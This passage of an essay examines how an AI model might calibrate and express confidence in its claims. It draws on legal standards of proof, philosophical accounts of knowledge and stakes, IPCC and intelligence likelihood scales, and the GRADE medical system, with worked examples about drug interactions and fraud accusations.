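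Often, though, the assistant has only a short question from a stranger. Suppose a hundred people ask whether the two medicines are safe together. Ninety are merely curious, with an error-cost ratio of 1, and ten are about to take the medicines, with a ratio of 9. If a true answer is worth the same to all of them and the assistant must either state the claim flatly to everyone or withhold it from everyone, it should use the average ratio, 1.8, which gives a threshold of about 64%. An assistant that is 80% sure would therefore state the claim. People would gain 0.44 points on average, but the curious would gain an average of 0.6 each, while those about to take the medicines would lose an average of 1.0 each.

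A few people with a lot to lose can also change the answer for everyone. If the ratio for those ten were 99, the average would be 10.8 and the threshold about 92%. The assistant would then withhold a flat statement from ninety people who could have used it.

This is the same problem as that of the physician and the veterinarian, but with more people involved. "Probably safe, about 80%, but check with a pharmacist before taking them" serves both groups much better than a flat statement or silence, since the curious can ignore the advice about the pharmacist. It also remains suitable if someone copies it elsewhere, whereas a flat statement that was good enough to settle an argument may end up on a forum where a patient reads it.

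### Whether knowledge depends on the stakes

The standards discussed so far require only that a flat statement be probable enough. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued for a stricter rule, that people should assert only what they know. This rule would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair response to a flat statement, even when the speaker never mentioned knowing. It would also explain why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds odd. Other philosophers defend weaker rules, such as Jennifer Lackey's, which requires only that the statement be reasonable for the speaker to believe.

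If Williamson is right, gating makes sense only if the stakes can affect whether someone knows something. Keith DeRose gives the standard example. A couple drive to the bank on a Friday to deposit their pay, and see a long queue. The husband remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on it, he can say he knows it will be open tomorrow. In a second version, a large and important cheque will bounce unless the money is in the account by Monday, and his wife points out that banks change their hours. It then seems right for him to say he doesn't know, and to go in and make sure, even though his evidence is the same as before.

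DeRose, a contextualist, thinks that the standard for "know" is higher in the second conversation than in the first, as the standard for "tall" is higher when people are discussing basketball players. Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), argued instead that the husband's stakes affect whether he knows. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach a similar view from the principle that people who know something can rationally act on it. On their view, the husband doesn't know that the bank will be open, because he can't rationally drive home without checking. On a more traditional view, he may know it in both cases, but in the second he should check anyway.

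On Stanley's view, whether someone knows something depends partly on their own stakes, which is awkward for an assistant that has none. It might count as knowing that two medicines are safe together when the user, with the same evidence and more to lose, would not. Stanley discusses a similar case, in which people with a lot to lose consult someone with little to lose. He suggests that they really want to find out whether that person would know if he or she shared their stakes. For an assistant, this would mean applying the user's stakes, as gating does.

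DeRose's view reaches that result more directly, since a worried user can raise the standard for the whole conversation. But it shares gating's drawback that the same words have different strengths on different occasions. The traditional view is closest to Jeffrey's, because it lets the stakes affect only what people do.

Experiments give the traditional view some support. David Rose and colleagues (2019) gave people in more than a dozen countries a version of the bank story, and found that the stakes hardly affected whether they said that the character knew. Ángel Pinillos (2012) did find an effect when he asked people how many times a student would have to proofread an essay before the student knew that it had no typing errors. The typical answer was two when little depended on the essay and five when a lot did. But Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer found a similar gap after replacing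 "knows" with words such as "guesses", so people may have been saying how often the student ought to check.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gave its models a rule of thumb: express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. It also asked for particular care where a wrong answer could have serious consequences. This is a mild form of gating, in which an assistant can usually leave out a 20% doubt about a quiz date but must mention the same doubt about two medicines. As with warnings, the stakes determine whether the assistant mentions its doubt, but not how large it says the doubt is. That approach avoids the worst problem with gating in serious cases, but a user still can't tell from an unqualified quiz answer how sure the assistant was.

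OpenAI has since revised the document several times. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). It then reorganised the guidance around five values in the edition of 29 October 2026, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also dropped much of the detailed style guidance and added advice on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend, which could help a model judge the stakes.

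In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous one and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice. According to a passage he quotes, the model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An assistant following this could tell someone that a one-in-five chance of a dangerous interaction is a serious risk. Expecting the user to take the risk would be less of an excuse for withholding the estimate.

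The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats stated confidence mainly as a matter of honesty. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is, which is close to what Jeffrey wanted from scientists. Stakes matter mostly when Claude decides whether and how to help. Because Claude usually can't verify who is asking, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Anthropic had mainly harmful requests in mind, but the same exercise would apply to the hundred people asking about medicines. Anthropic also lists needless caveats among the signs of overcaution, so Claude can't follow the constitution just by hedging everything.

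Neither company appears to give its models a numerical threshold, so a model has to judge for itself how likely a claim is. At least under OpenAI's 2025 rule, it also has to judge whether the remaining doubt would matter to the person asking.

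## Whether proof is more than high probability

Many legal scholars think a high probability of guilt isn't the same as proof of it. An assistant that knew the exact probability of every claim could apply any of these thresholds, but in their view it would still lack something that courts require. The opposing position, legal probabilism, uses probability theory to analyse evidence and verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes it as a minority view among legal scholars. If the majority is right, an assistant that treats "beyond a reasonable doubt" as 90% could make accusations that meet that threshold but that no court would accept.

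### The rodeo and the brokers

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued against probability thresholds in 1977 with an imaginary rodeo. A thousand people are in the seats, but 501 of them didn't pay. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. They pick one spectator at random and sue for the price of admission. The probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, just enough for a preponderance of the evidence, so by that standard the spectator should lose. Cohen thought that "our intuitions of justice revolt" against such a verdict. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence*, a 2015 article that quotes the case, agrees that a judgment resting only on such numbers can offend basic ideas of fairness.

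The same evidence applies to every spectator. If the organisers sued all thousand, they would collect a thousand admission fees, although everyone agrees that 499 people had already paid. A rule that minimises errors recommends this outcome, because finding against every spectator produces 499 wrong verdicts, compared with 501 if the court finds for all of them. If both kinds of error count equally, each verdict for the organisers is worth an average of 0.002 points (0.501 − 0.499).

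Raising the probability threshold doesn't solve the problem. In Charles Nesson's 1979 hypothetical, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. Each is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the 91% threshold implied by Blackstone's ratio, but few people would call that proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A 99.9% threshold would fail in the same way if all but one of 2,000 prisoners took part.

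An assistant could face a similar case if investigators established that 95 of a firm's 100 brokers took part in a fraud, and a user asked whether a particular broker was a fraudster. Suppose the assistant knows only that she works there. The 95% probability passes the 90% gate, and if a true accusation gains 1 point and a false one loses 9, a flat accusation is worth 0.5 points on average (0.95 − 0.45). If users asked about every broker, the assistant would accuse all 100, including the five who took no part. Under the labelling version, it would attach the words "beyond a reasonable doubt" to each accusation. If it reported "95%" instead, as Jeffrey would, it would express some doubt, but the user still wouldn't learn that it has no evidence about this broker in particular.

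Courts are less consistent than these puzzles suggest. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a woman couldn't win just because the odds somewhat favoured her claim that the defendant's bus had caused her accident. But in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let market shares determine liability when a plaintiff couldn't show which company had made the drug that harmed her. Some American appeals courts also accept convictions that rest almost entirely on a "cold hit", where police find the defendant by searching a DNA database. In *Recent work on the proof paradox*, Ross counts DNA evidence among the practical reasons to care about these puzzles.

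A probabilist can also reject the intuition. Eyewitnesses often make mistakes, so a court that trusts them over better statistics may convict more innocent people. Few writers have taken this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and most have tried to explain what the statistics lack.

### Evidence about this person

A second hypothetical broker, at another firm, has her signature on a set of falsified invoices, and the assistant is 95% sure that she committed fraud too. A threshold doesn't distinguish between the two brokers, but four well-known accounts of legal proof do.

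Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the difference is causal. If the second broker is guilty, her signature is on the invoices because she committed the fraud. The first broker's conduct doesn't explain why so many of her colleagues are fraudsters. Her own guilt would add one to the 95, though, so Thomson needs to say why this causal link is of the wrong kind.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) ask instead whether a belief is "sensitive", meaning that the person would probably not have held it if it were false. If the second broker were innocent, her signature would probably not be on the invoices, and the assistant would have had no reason to accuse her. But the assistant would have accused the first broker even if she were innocent, because 94 of the hundred brokers would still have been guilty.

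Enoch and his colleagues don't think courts should accept more wrongful verdicts just to have sensitive beliefs. They care about sensitivity because of incentives. If working at the firm is enough to convict a broker, staying honest doesn't protect her. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) similarly holds that considerations of knowledge and justification, apart from accuracy, don't straightforwardly support a ban on verdicts based on statistics. The incentive argument applies to an assistant if many employers and clients consult it, because an honest broker would then have the same reputation as her colleagues.

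Martin Smith asks what would need explaining if the evidence were misleading. If the second broker is innocent, something must explain the invoices, such as a forgery. If the first is innocent, she is one of the five, which needs no further explanation. Smith calls the support the invoices provide "normic support", which doesn't depend on how high the probability is. A witness who is right 80% of the time can provide it, but the odds in a million-ticket lottery provide none for the claim that a particular ticket will lose.

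A drawback of Smith's account is that it puts cold hits in the same group as the rodeo, because a coincidental DNA match would be extremely unlikely but wouldn't need a special explanation. Enoch and his colleagues treat the two differently. In one Missouri case, the court put the chance that someone else had left the DNA at one in a quintillion, and it is hard to believe that a typical eyewitness is better evidence than that.

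Smith's test may also exclude much of what a language model recalls without a source. Models produce fluent falsehoods often enough that another one hardly needs explaining, even if the model is right 95% of the time on that kind of question. But if the model quotes a court record and the record is wrong, that error does need explaining.

Sarah Moss (2018) requires knowledge, but she thinks that people can know probabilities as well as plain facts. On her account, a civil claim succeeds if the jurors know that it is at least 50% likely to be true. A criminal conviction requires them to know that the defendant is extremely likely to be guilty, or simply that the defendant is guilty. Jurors in the rodeo case don't even know that the spectator probably didn't pay, because they can't rule out that the spectator is one of the 499 who did.

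If Moss is right, "she probably committed fraud" goes beyond what the assistant knows about the first broker, just as the flat accusation does. The assistant could instead say that investigators implicated 95 of the firm's 100 brokers and that it has found nothing about her individually. All four accounts allow this statement, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them. The user may still infer that she is probably guilty, but they can see what that inference is based on.

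The puzzles matter much less for the two medicines. Someone comparing medicines wants to know how other patients fared, and a patient who turns out to be an exception suffers no injustice. The rodeo case therefore supports an extra requirement for accusations against individuals, that some of the evidence be about the accused, but it doesn't show that thresholds are useless elsewhere.

### Base rates in claims about individuals

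Evidence about a particular person still has to be combined with a base rate, which is how common the thing is before anyone looks at that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant whose blood matches blood from a crime scene, on a test that matches 5% of unconnected people by coincidence. If the probability that the defendant left the blood was 1% before the test, it is only about 17% after the match, not the 95% that someone might infer from the 5% rate of coincidental matches. Among 1,000 defendants with the same 1% probability, about 10 would have left the blood and match, while about 50 others would match by coincidence.

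An assistant can make this mistake with a name. A user asks about their accountant, John Smith, and the assistant finds a report that a John Smith in the same city committed fraud. If the city has twenty men of that name, the chance that the report is about the accountant starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Now the report adds that the fraudster was an accountant. If one in ten of the other John Smiths is an accountant, this detail is ten times as likely to fit the user's John Smith if he is the fraudster as if he isn't. That number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting odds by it:

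1/19 × 10 = 10/19.

Odds of 10 to 19 are a probability of about 34%. Reaching 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, from starting odds of 1 to 19 would take a likelihood ratio of 9 × 19 = 171. A matching date of birth could provide a ratio that high, but a matching profession can't.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* applies the same formula to tools that flag defendants as likely to be violent. If 3% of released defendants are rearrested for violence, a flag must have a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right even half the time. Published evidence suggests that current tools reach ratios of 2 to 6. Recalibrating their scores can make the stated probabilities more accurate, but it can't raise this ratio. With a ratio of 4, an accurately calibrated tool would report an 11% chance that a flagged defendant will be rearrested for violence.

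Courts can't fairly start from whatever base rate predicts best. If members of one ethnic group started with a higher probability of guilt, it would take less evidence to convict an innocent person from that group. The presumption of innocence seems to require a very low starting probability for everyone, although nobody has settled whether that means one in a thousand or one in a million. An assistant has good reason to count the John Smiths in a city, but it shouldn't raise its suspicion of one of them because of his ethnicity, even if that would make its guesses slightly more accurate.

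The choice of comparison group can also change the answer. Officers at JFK Airport arrested Charles Shonubi in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in balloons he had swallowed. To estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, a prosecution expert used the amounts seized from 117 other Nigerian smugglers, and calculated a 99% chance that the total was at least 2,090.2 grams. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, so toll collectors were another possible comparison group. Statistical tests can rule out that group, because the job doesn't predict how much heroin a smuggler carries, but they don't always leave just one group. A federal appeals court rejected the estimate as a basis for Shonubi's sentence because it wanted evidence specific to him.

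### How much evidence a probability rests on

In a small study, four of the five patients who took two medicines together had no reaction. In a larger study, 400 of 500 had none. Both studies suggest that about 80% of patients will be fine. If five of the next ten patients have a reaction, the first figure falls to 60%, but the second falls only to 79%. The larger study has more weight of evidence, an idea John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921. Weight is how much relevant evidence a probability rests on, which is separate from how high the probability is. A threshold based only on probability ignores weight.

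Dale Nance (2016) argues that evidence at a trial should be reasonably complete, including whatever a conscientious investigation would have produced. Suppose that a bus hits someone, and the only evidence about who owns it is that one company runs 80% of the buses in town. The victim might have been able to get the timetables or question the drivers, so the court can blame them for the gap. This argument works less well for the rodeo, where there is no more evidence to find. Like the bus victim, an assistant can usually look for more evidence, in its case by running another search. The investigators of the small-plane accident that Gemini got wrong also considered how complete the evidence was, and left the cause undetermined because the maintenance records were missing.

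Some probabilists would include weight in the probability itself. *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* (Lazic, 2026) suggests raising the likelihood ratio to a power c, which is 1 when the evidence is complete and lower when it isn't. If the starting odds are even and the likelihood ratio is 9, the probability is 90%. If c is 0.5, the ratio falls to 3 and the probability to 75%, so the claim no longer meets the illustrative figure for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

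Lazic admits that choosing c may be hard. The discount also raises low probabilities as well as lowering high ones, which is a problem for accusations. If incomplete evidence favours innocence by 9 to 1, the same discount raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 25%. An assistant would become more suspicious of someone because it had not finished looking into them. It seems better to ask separately whether the assistant has checked what a careful person would check. Some reporting scales grade the evidence separately from the likelihood.

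### Comparing explanations

Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen think judges and juries mostly compare explanations. According to their relative plausibility theory, a plaintiff meets the preponderance standard by offering a better explanation of the evidence than the defendant does. Clear and convincing evidence requires a much better one. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires a plausible explanation in which the defendant is guilty and no plausible one in which the defendant is innocent. A good explanation covers most of the evidence, is consistent, fits what people already know, and doesn't need many unlikely assumptions.

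This gives the expected result for the rodeo, since "he climbed the fence" explains a spectator's presence no better than "he paid". Before accusing the second broker, an assistant would also have to work out the best innocent explanation of the invoices, perhaps that a colleague used her login, and say why the evidence counts against it. This would be useful because a model can report a probability of 95% without considering any such explanation.

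Edward Cheng (2013) argued that a civil court should use a ratio to compare the probability of the plaintiff's story with that of each specific story the defendant could tell, instead of asking whether the plaintiff's story is more than 50% probable. If the plaintiff's story has a probability of 40% and two alternatives have 30% each, the plaintiff wins. Cheng also argued that the rodeo statistics have a likelihood ratio of 1, because the organisers could present them against any spectator, whether or not that person had paid. Christian Dahlman (2020) counters that, on plausible assumptions, the ratio is well above 1.

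Cheng's rule suits a court better than an assistant. A court must find for one side, so choosing the likelier story makes some sense, but an assistant can say that it doesn't know. If it named an explanation with a 40% probability as the cause of an accident, it would be wrong more often than right. Requiring a much higher ratio wouldn't rule out this kind of error. An explanation with a probability of 45% beats each of eleven rivals at 5% by nine to one, but it is still probably false.

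Lazic argues that relative plausibility and probabilism are compatible because they describe the same task at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from how it computes it. For example, a program can use any of several procedures to sort numbers from low to high. On Lazic's account, relative plausibility describes the jury's task, which is to compare explanations, and probability theory provides a procedure for doing it consistently. The argument relies on a result by the physicist Richard Cox, who showed that degrees of plausibility obey the rules of probability if they satisfy certain consistency conditions. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then their posterior odds, which are the probability of one given the evidence divided by the probability of the other given the same evidence.

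This answers the complaint that jurors don't calculate, since a procedure can be a standard for good reasoning without describing how jurors actually think. It also shows how probability can take account of coherence and simplicity. But it doesn't resolve the rodeo case, where the posterior odds that a spectator didn't pay are 501 to 499, which still favours the organisers. Anyone who thinks the organisers should lose must reject the rule that better odds are enough, whichever level the rule belongs to.

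### Single claims and whole answers

Cohen raised another difficulty that matters for long answers. A plaintiff usually has to prove several things. If two of them are independent and each is 70% likely, each passes the 50% threshold, but the chance that both are true is only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Courts still seem to treat a claim as proved once each part is proved.

Lazic replies that the law requires only that each part meet the standard, so nobody needs the 49% figure. He adds that the combined odds still favour the plaintiff, by (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3), or about 5.4 to 1. But those odds compare the 49% chance that both parts are true with the 9% chance that both are false. They leave out the 42% chance that exactly one is true, in which case the plaintiff should still lose. Cheng's approach has a similar weakness. It compares the 49% with each alternative separately (21%, 21% and 9%), so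 the plaintiff wins every comparison even though the alternatives add up to 51%.

For an assistant, the effect grows with the length of the answer. Ten independent claims that are each 95% likely are all true with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With forty such claims, as on a full page, the probability is about 13%. To be 90% sure that all ten are right, the assistant would need to be about 99% sure of each.

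Claims in one answer are rarely independent. If ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, come from the same report, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that all are true could be as high as 95%. If no two of them can be wrong at once, that chance could be as low as 50%. In every case, the expected number of false claims is 0.5.

Whether the tier should apply to each claim or to the whole answer depends on what the user will do with the answer. Someone who asks for the dates of ten battles can use nine correct ones, so the assistant should judge each date separately. If a right claim gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, ten claims at 95% gain an average of 0.5 points each, or 5 in total. But if the ten claims are steps in a dosage calculation, one mistake can make the result dangerous. The result is only 60% likely to be right, so under the same scoring, stating it without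 a hedge loses about 3 points on average.

An accusation of fraud resembles the dosage calculation. Broadly, the broker must have said something false, known it was false, meant to deceive someone, and caused them to rely on it. If each part is independently 95% likely, each meets a 90% threshold, but the whole accusation is only about 81% likely and doesn't. The assistant should therefore apply the tier to the whole accusation. It can still state the parts it has established, such as that the invoices were false, without saying that the broker committed fraud.

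### Standards that weigh arguments

Carneades, a model of argument, defines standards of proof without using probabilities. The original version, presented in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007), represents a dispute as a network of statements and the arguments for and against them. A statement is acceptable if the arguments meet the standard assigned to it. The weakest standard, "scintilla of evidence", requires one usable argument in favour, meaning one whose premises hold. "Best argument" requires a usable argument in favour that has priority over every usable argument against. "Dialectical validity" requires that there be no usable argument against. Gordon and colleagues don't claim that any of these captures an actual legal standard.

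The model also specifies who has to support each premise. If an assistant relies on an expert's opinion, it must show that the person is an expert in the field and made the claim. It can assume that the expert is credible and had evidence until someone questions this. Disagreement from other experts is an "exception", which defeats the argument if the other side establishes it.

Gordon and colleagues use a murder trial to show how a standard changes the result. The defendant claims self-defence, and a witness testifies that the victim attacked him with a knife. A second witness says that the defendant had time to run away. If neither testimony has priority, the claim stands in a criminal trial, because the prosecution must disprove it, but would fail on the same arguments in a civil trial, where the defendant must prove it.

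In *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, Gordon and Walton later gave each argument a weight between 0 and 1 and defined rules for the three legal tiers. The table applies these rules to the second broker, with invented numbers. The argument from the invoices has a weight of 0.8, and the argument that a colleague used her login has 0.3. The thresholds are α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2.

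| Standard | Rule | The second broker |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one usable argument supports the claim | Met |
| Preponderance | The strongest argument for outweighs the strongest against | Met: 0.8 is more than 0.3 |
| Clear and convincing | Also, the strongest argument for exceeds α, and its lead exceeds β | Met: 0.8 is more than 0.5, and the lead of 0.5 is more than 0.3 |
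| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Also, the strongest argument against is below γ | Not met: 0.3 is not below 0.2 |

The assistant could say that the evidence against her is clear and convincing but doesn't meet the highest standard, because the colleague might have used her login. If logs then showed that the colleague had no access to her account, the claim would meet that standard. Given only a probability, the user wouldn't know which fact to check.

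Only the strongest argument on each side counts, so a second set of invoices with the same weight would change nothing. Gordon and Walton don't add weights because arguments are seldom independent. Two witnesses who agree are normally more convincing than one, but less so if they come from a group whose members tend to back up each other's lies. In this version, whoever judges the arguments has to decide how much weight to give a combination. Gordon says in "Formalizing Balancing Arguments" (*COMMA 2016 Proceedings*) that version 4 of the Carneades software handles cumulative arguments better.

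The "audience", which in a trial is the judge or jury, assigns the weights, and the rules for the particular kind of dialogue set the thresholds. In Gordon and Walton's later model, described in *Formalizing Balancing Arguments*, someone has to write a separate function for calculating weights for each type of argument, such as an appeal to expert opinion. Walton and Gordon (2017), in *Cumulative Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Informal Logic*, use such functions to make an argument stronger or weaker.

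Gordon and Walton reject probabilities for this purpose because they think probability theory applies only where statistics are available, which they often aren't in a factual dispute. Most probabilists would answer that a probability can express a careful judgment without statistics behind it. A developer can also check whether an assistant's probabilities are well calibrated, but can't check weights this way because a weight of 0.8 doesn't predict how often a claim is true. The rules also don't prevent an accusation based on statistics alone. If the audience gives a weight of 0.95 to the argument that 95 of a firm's 100 brokers took part in a fraud, and nobody offers an argument on the first broker's behalf, the claim against her meets the highest standard.

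## Scales built for reporting rather than for verdicts

In Gordon and Walton's model, an accusation can meet the highest standard of proof just because nobody has argued for the accused. Trials make this less likely by letting each side attack the other's case. An assistant usually finds the evidence, judges it and writes the answer alone. Differences like this suggest that developers should borrow scales from people who report uncertain findings, such as climate scientists and intelligence analysts, rather than from courts.

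### How answering a question differs from trying a case

Courts apply standards of proof to disputes they have to resolve. *Causation Truth Law* says that on questions of cause and effect they "have no choice but to decide", even when there is little scientific evidence. *Decisional Dimensions in Expert Witness Testimony* adds that a trial exists to settle a particular dispute within a reasonable time, and is not a cheap way to answer general empirical questions. This pressure to decide makes a bare preponderance acceptable in court. An assistant isn't under the same pressure, so when a user asks what caused a fire, it may serve them well to answer that nobody knows yet.

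A jury also has to rely on the evidence the two sides present, and a juror who researched a drug at home could cause a mistrial. An assistant can run another search, which may help more than any choice of threshold. Suppose again that it is 80% sure two medicines are safe together, that a true statement gains 1 point, and that a false one loses 9. If it can only state this flatly or say nothing, it should say nothing and score 0. Now suppose it can check a database of drug interactions that is right 95% of the time. The chance that the medicines are safe and the database lists them as safe is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. The chance that they are dangerous and the database still lists them as safe is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. If the assistant makes the statement only when the database lists them as safe, its average score is 0.76 − 0.09, or 0.67 points. The search therefore adds 0.67 points, before deducting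 anything for the time or money it takes.

Courts don't rely on the standard of proof alone, either. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instruction on the burden of proof as the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". In *The Ethics of Communicating Scientific Uncertainty* (Austin, Gray and colleagues, 2015), the lawyer Jim Hilbert explains that American lawyers interpret events in their client's favour and often pick the most favourable experts. They are comfortable doing so because they expect the other side to do the same. An assistant that borrowed only the standard of proof would have no opponent to challenge its claims. A developer could have a second model argue the other side, but that might help just as much with any other scale.

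The expert witness has the courtroom job most like the assistant's. A doctor or engineer tells the jury what the evidence shows, and the jury decides whether it is enough. Some courts have required experts to say they hold an opinion to a reasonable degree of medical or scientific certainty. Traynor (2015), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty*, reports that the American Law Institute, which publishes influential restatements of American law, criticises this requirement because doctors and scientists have no such standard, so experts must get its meaning from the lawyer who hired them or from their own imagination. The institute would rather establish how sure experts are by questioning them. An assistant that called medical evidence "clear and convincing" would face the same difficulty, since medicine has no standard of that name.

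George Gray, the risk specialist on Hilbert's panel, says that the norm in science is to disclose uncertainty and, ideally, its size. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that experts should tell decision-makers candidly what they do and don't know. It also warns that if experts hesitate too much, other people's overstated claims may displace theirs.

### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

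Hundreds of scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, and they need to use the same words in the same way. The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note*, written in 2010, gives them one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. The table shows the likelihood scale beside the one in ICD 203, the US intelligence directive.

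| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

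The same word can mean different things on the two scales. A 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The word has no fixed legal meaning either. Traynor mentions a 2002 decision in which California's highest court held that "likely", in a statute on sexually violent predators, did not mean a probability above 50%. An assistant that used one of these scales would have to tell users which one, and even then readers often take the words to mean less extreme probabilities than the official ranges.

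The confidence scale rates the basis for a finding, from very low to very high. Authors consider the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and judge it limited, medium or robust. They also judge whether agreement is low, medium or high, and write a "traceable account" of how they reached these judgments. Future Earth's article *Medium confusion* found that the panel's 2014 report on the impacts of climate change used the terms for evidence and agreement more often than the probability terms.

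Those terms can't replace a probability. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, warns that scales of evidence and agreement may mislead if used alone, because decisions depend on how probable each answer is. A million tosses of a coin can be robust evidence that it is fair, but the next toss is still 50-50. More evidence can also reduce confidence by revealing problems that nobody had considered. The IPCC partly avoids this difficulty by generally reserving likelihood terms for findings in which it has high or very high confidence.

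The IPCC does let consequences affect what its authors report. It tells them to include low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and to describe improbable outcomes that would do great damage. A report may therefore discuss the collapse of an ice sheet but leave out a slightly wetter spring that is just as improbable. But "unlikely" means the same range of probabilities in both cases. The same rule would apply to a warning about the two medicines.

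Experts can disagree on a rating even when the scale was made for reporting. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, uses words without percentages, such as "probably" and "possibly" carcinogenic. Gray points out in Austin and colleagues that IARC classed mobile phones as "possibly carcinogenic" after reviewing the same data as two US agencies. The Food and Drug Administration saw no increased health risk, and the National Cancer Institute found no evidence that the phones' radiation could cause brain cancer. Two assistants could disagree in the same way about whether evidence was "clear and convincing".

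### Intelligence estimates

US intelligence agencies have tried numbers as well as words. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes how Samuel Wilson, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. The agency experimented with percentages in January 1976.

ICD 203, issued in 2015, gives analysts the seven terms in the table. Analysts can also state how confident they are in a judgment, but must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader might remember only the word "high".

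The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, distinguish their own assumptions and judgments from what the sources reported, and consider alternatives. These requirements might help an assistant more than the seven terms would. Unlike "likely," a statement such as "A 2021 review found no interaction, and I'm assuming you take the usual dose" gives the user two things to check.

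Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, examine the 2011 debate over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team pursuing him put the chance as high as 95%, the agency's deputy director said 60%, and some others went as low as 30% or 40%. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker can always condense such a range into one figure. If President Obama had given equal weight to estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, for example, he would have reached about 69%. They think statements of confidence are most useful when they indicate how far new information might move that figure.

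An assistant can apply this to the medicines by saying how much further checking could change its estimate. It might say "About 80%, but a pharmacist who saw your full prescription list could change that a lot", so the user knows that checking is worthwhile. If it instead says "About 80%, and more checking is unlikely to change it", the user knows they will have to decide despite the remaining doubt.

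The analysts had to estimate how likely it was that bin Laden was there, and the president had to weigh that against the danger of a raid. He ordered the raid even though most of the estimates were below the 90% used for proof beyond a reasonable doubt in the earlier examples.

### Evidence and recommendations in medicine

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system that the World Health Organization and many other bodies use to write medical guidelines. It separates how certain the evidence is from how strongly to recommend acting on it, two judgments that the gating version combines.

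Reviewers rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, separately for each outcome, such as deaths or serious bleeds. High certainty means they are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate. Very low certainty means the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have a risk of bias, contradict each other, don't directly address the question or are too small to give a precise answer, or if unpublished results seem to be missing. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large or increases with the dose.

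The GRADE working group has also suggested wording for each level. With high certainty, a reviewer writes that a treatment reduces deaths. With moderate certainty, the reviewer writes that it "probably" reduces them, with low certainty that it "may" reduce them, and with very low certainty that the evidence is "very uncertain". This rule for how strongly to assert a claim is much like the one an assistant needs, and it does not take into account how bad a mistake would be.

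A guideline panel considers consequences when it decides whether to make a strong or a weak recommendation. It weighs the treatment's benefits against its harms, and also considers how certain the evidence is, what patients value, and often what the treatment costs. A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, while a weak one means that many would but some would not.

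A strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence. Observational studies linked Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, to aspirin use in children with chickenpox. The GRADE working group used this as an example of low-quality evidence that still justified a strong recommendation to use paracetamol instead, because it relieves pain and fever about as well. Under GRADE, a doctor can firmly say "don't give this child aspirin" without claiming to have proved that aspirin causes the syndrome.

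The separation isn't complete, because a panel has to judge how large a difference would matter to patients before it can decide whether a study is precise enough. Douglas described this kind of early value judgment in dioxin research.

### The two medicines under GRADE and under the legal tiers

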